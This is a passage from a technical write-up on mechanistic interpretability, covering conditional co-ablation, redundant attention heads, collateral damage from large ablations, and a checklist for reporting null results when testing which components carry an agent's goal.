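Testing every combination of channels in a 128-channel layer would mean testing 8,128 pairs and 341,376 sets of three. Once the researcher has a first set, conditional co-ablation avoids most of this work, because it needs only two runs for each remaining component, plus two reference runs. Gong and colleagues did this for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one graphics processor. The test would take far longer on an agent that has to play a whole game in each run.

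Mueller suggests building up a set greedily, adding whichever component increases the effect most. If the components are exact copies, removing any one of them has no effect, so a search by removal has no basis for choosing the first. Starting from a run without the target and restoring components does produce an effect that can guide the search, at least when a single copy is enough.

Larger ablations also do more collateral damage. Removing the three name movers together with the eight backups lowered the margin by 1.30, about twice the sum of the eleven separate effects. This is strong evidence of redundancy because random sets of the same size showed no such excess. But a large loss on its own is a poor guide. With the name movers and the documented backups removed, the model still chose the right name in 71% of cases. When the researchers instead removed the name movers and eight heads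 chosen by AtP\*, a less relevant set, accuracy fell to 18% and predictions on unrelated text shifted about five times as much.

For an agent, the corresponding check is whether its other skills survive. If it no longer reaches the marked square after losing forty channels but also walks into walls, the experiment shows that it needs those channels to get around. A null result doesn't have this problem, because an agent that keeps its course despite heavy damage has clearly not lost what guides it. The more channels the researcher removed, the fewer places remain where a copy of it could be.

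### Reporting a null result

1. Say which claim the result is meant to support: that the behaviour doesn't need this component, that the component doesn't carry the goal, or that there is no goal.
2. Give the component, the replacement value and the dose, and confirm from the activations that the edit lasted.
3. Test situations in which the old and new targets call for different actions, and report the change in scores, with its uncertainty, next to the actions.
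4. Patch in both directions, using a run that has no target as one of the two.
5. After the removal, search again for components whose effect has grown, and freeze them to see whether they were responsible.
6. Before removing several components together, name the suspected copies and predict the outcome. Compare it with random sets of the same size and with the system's other skills.
7. Run the whole procedure on systems with a planted goal and on systems without it. Report the misses and false alarms as counts, or state that the power is unknown.
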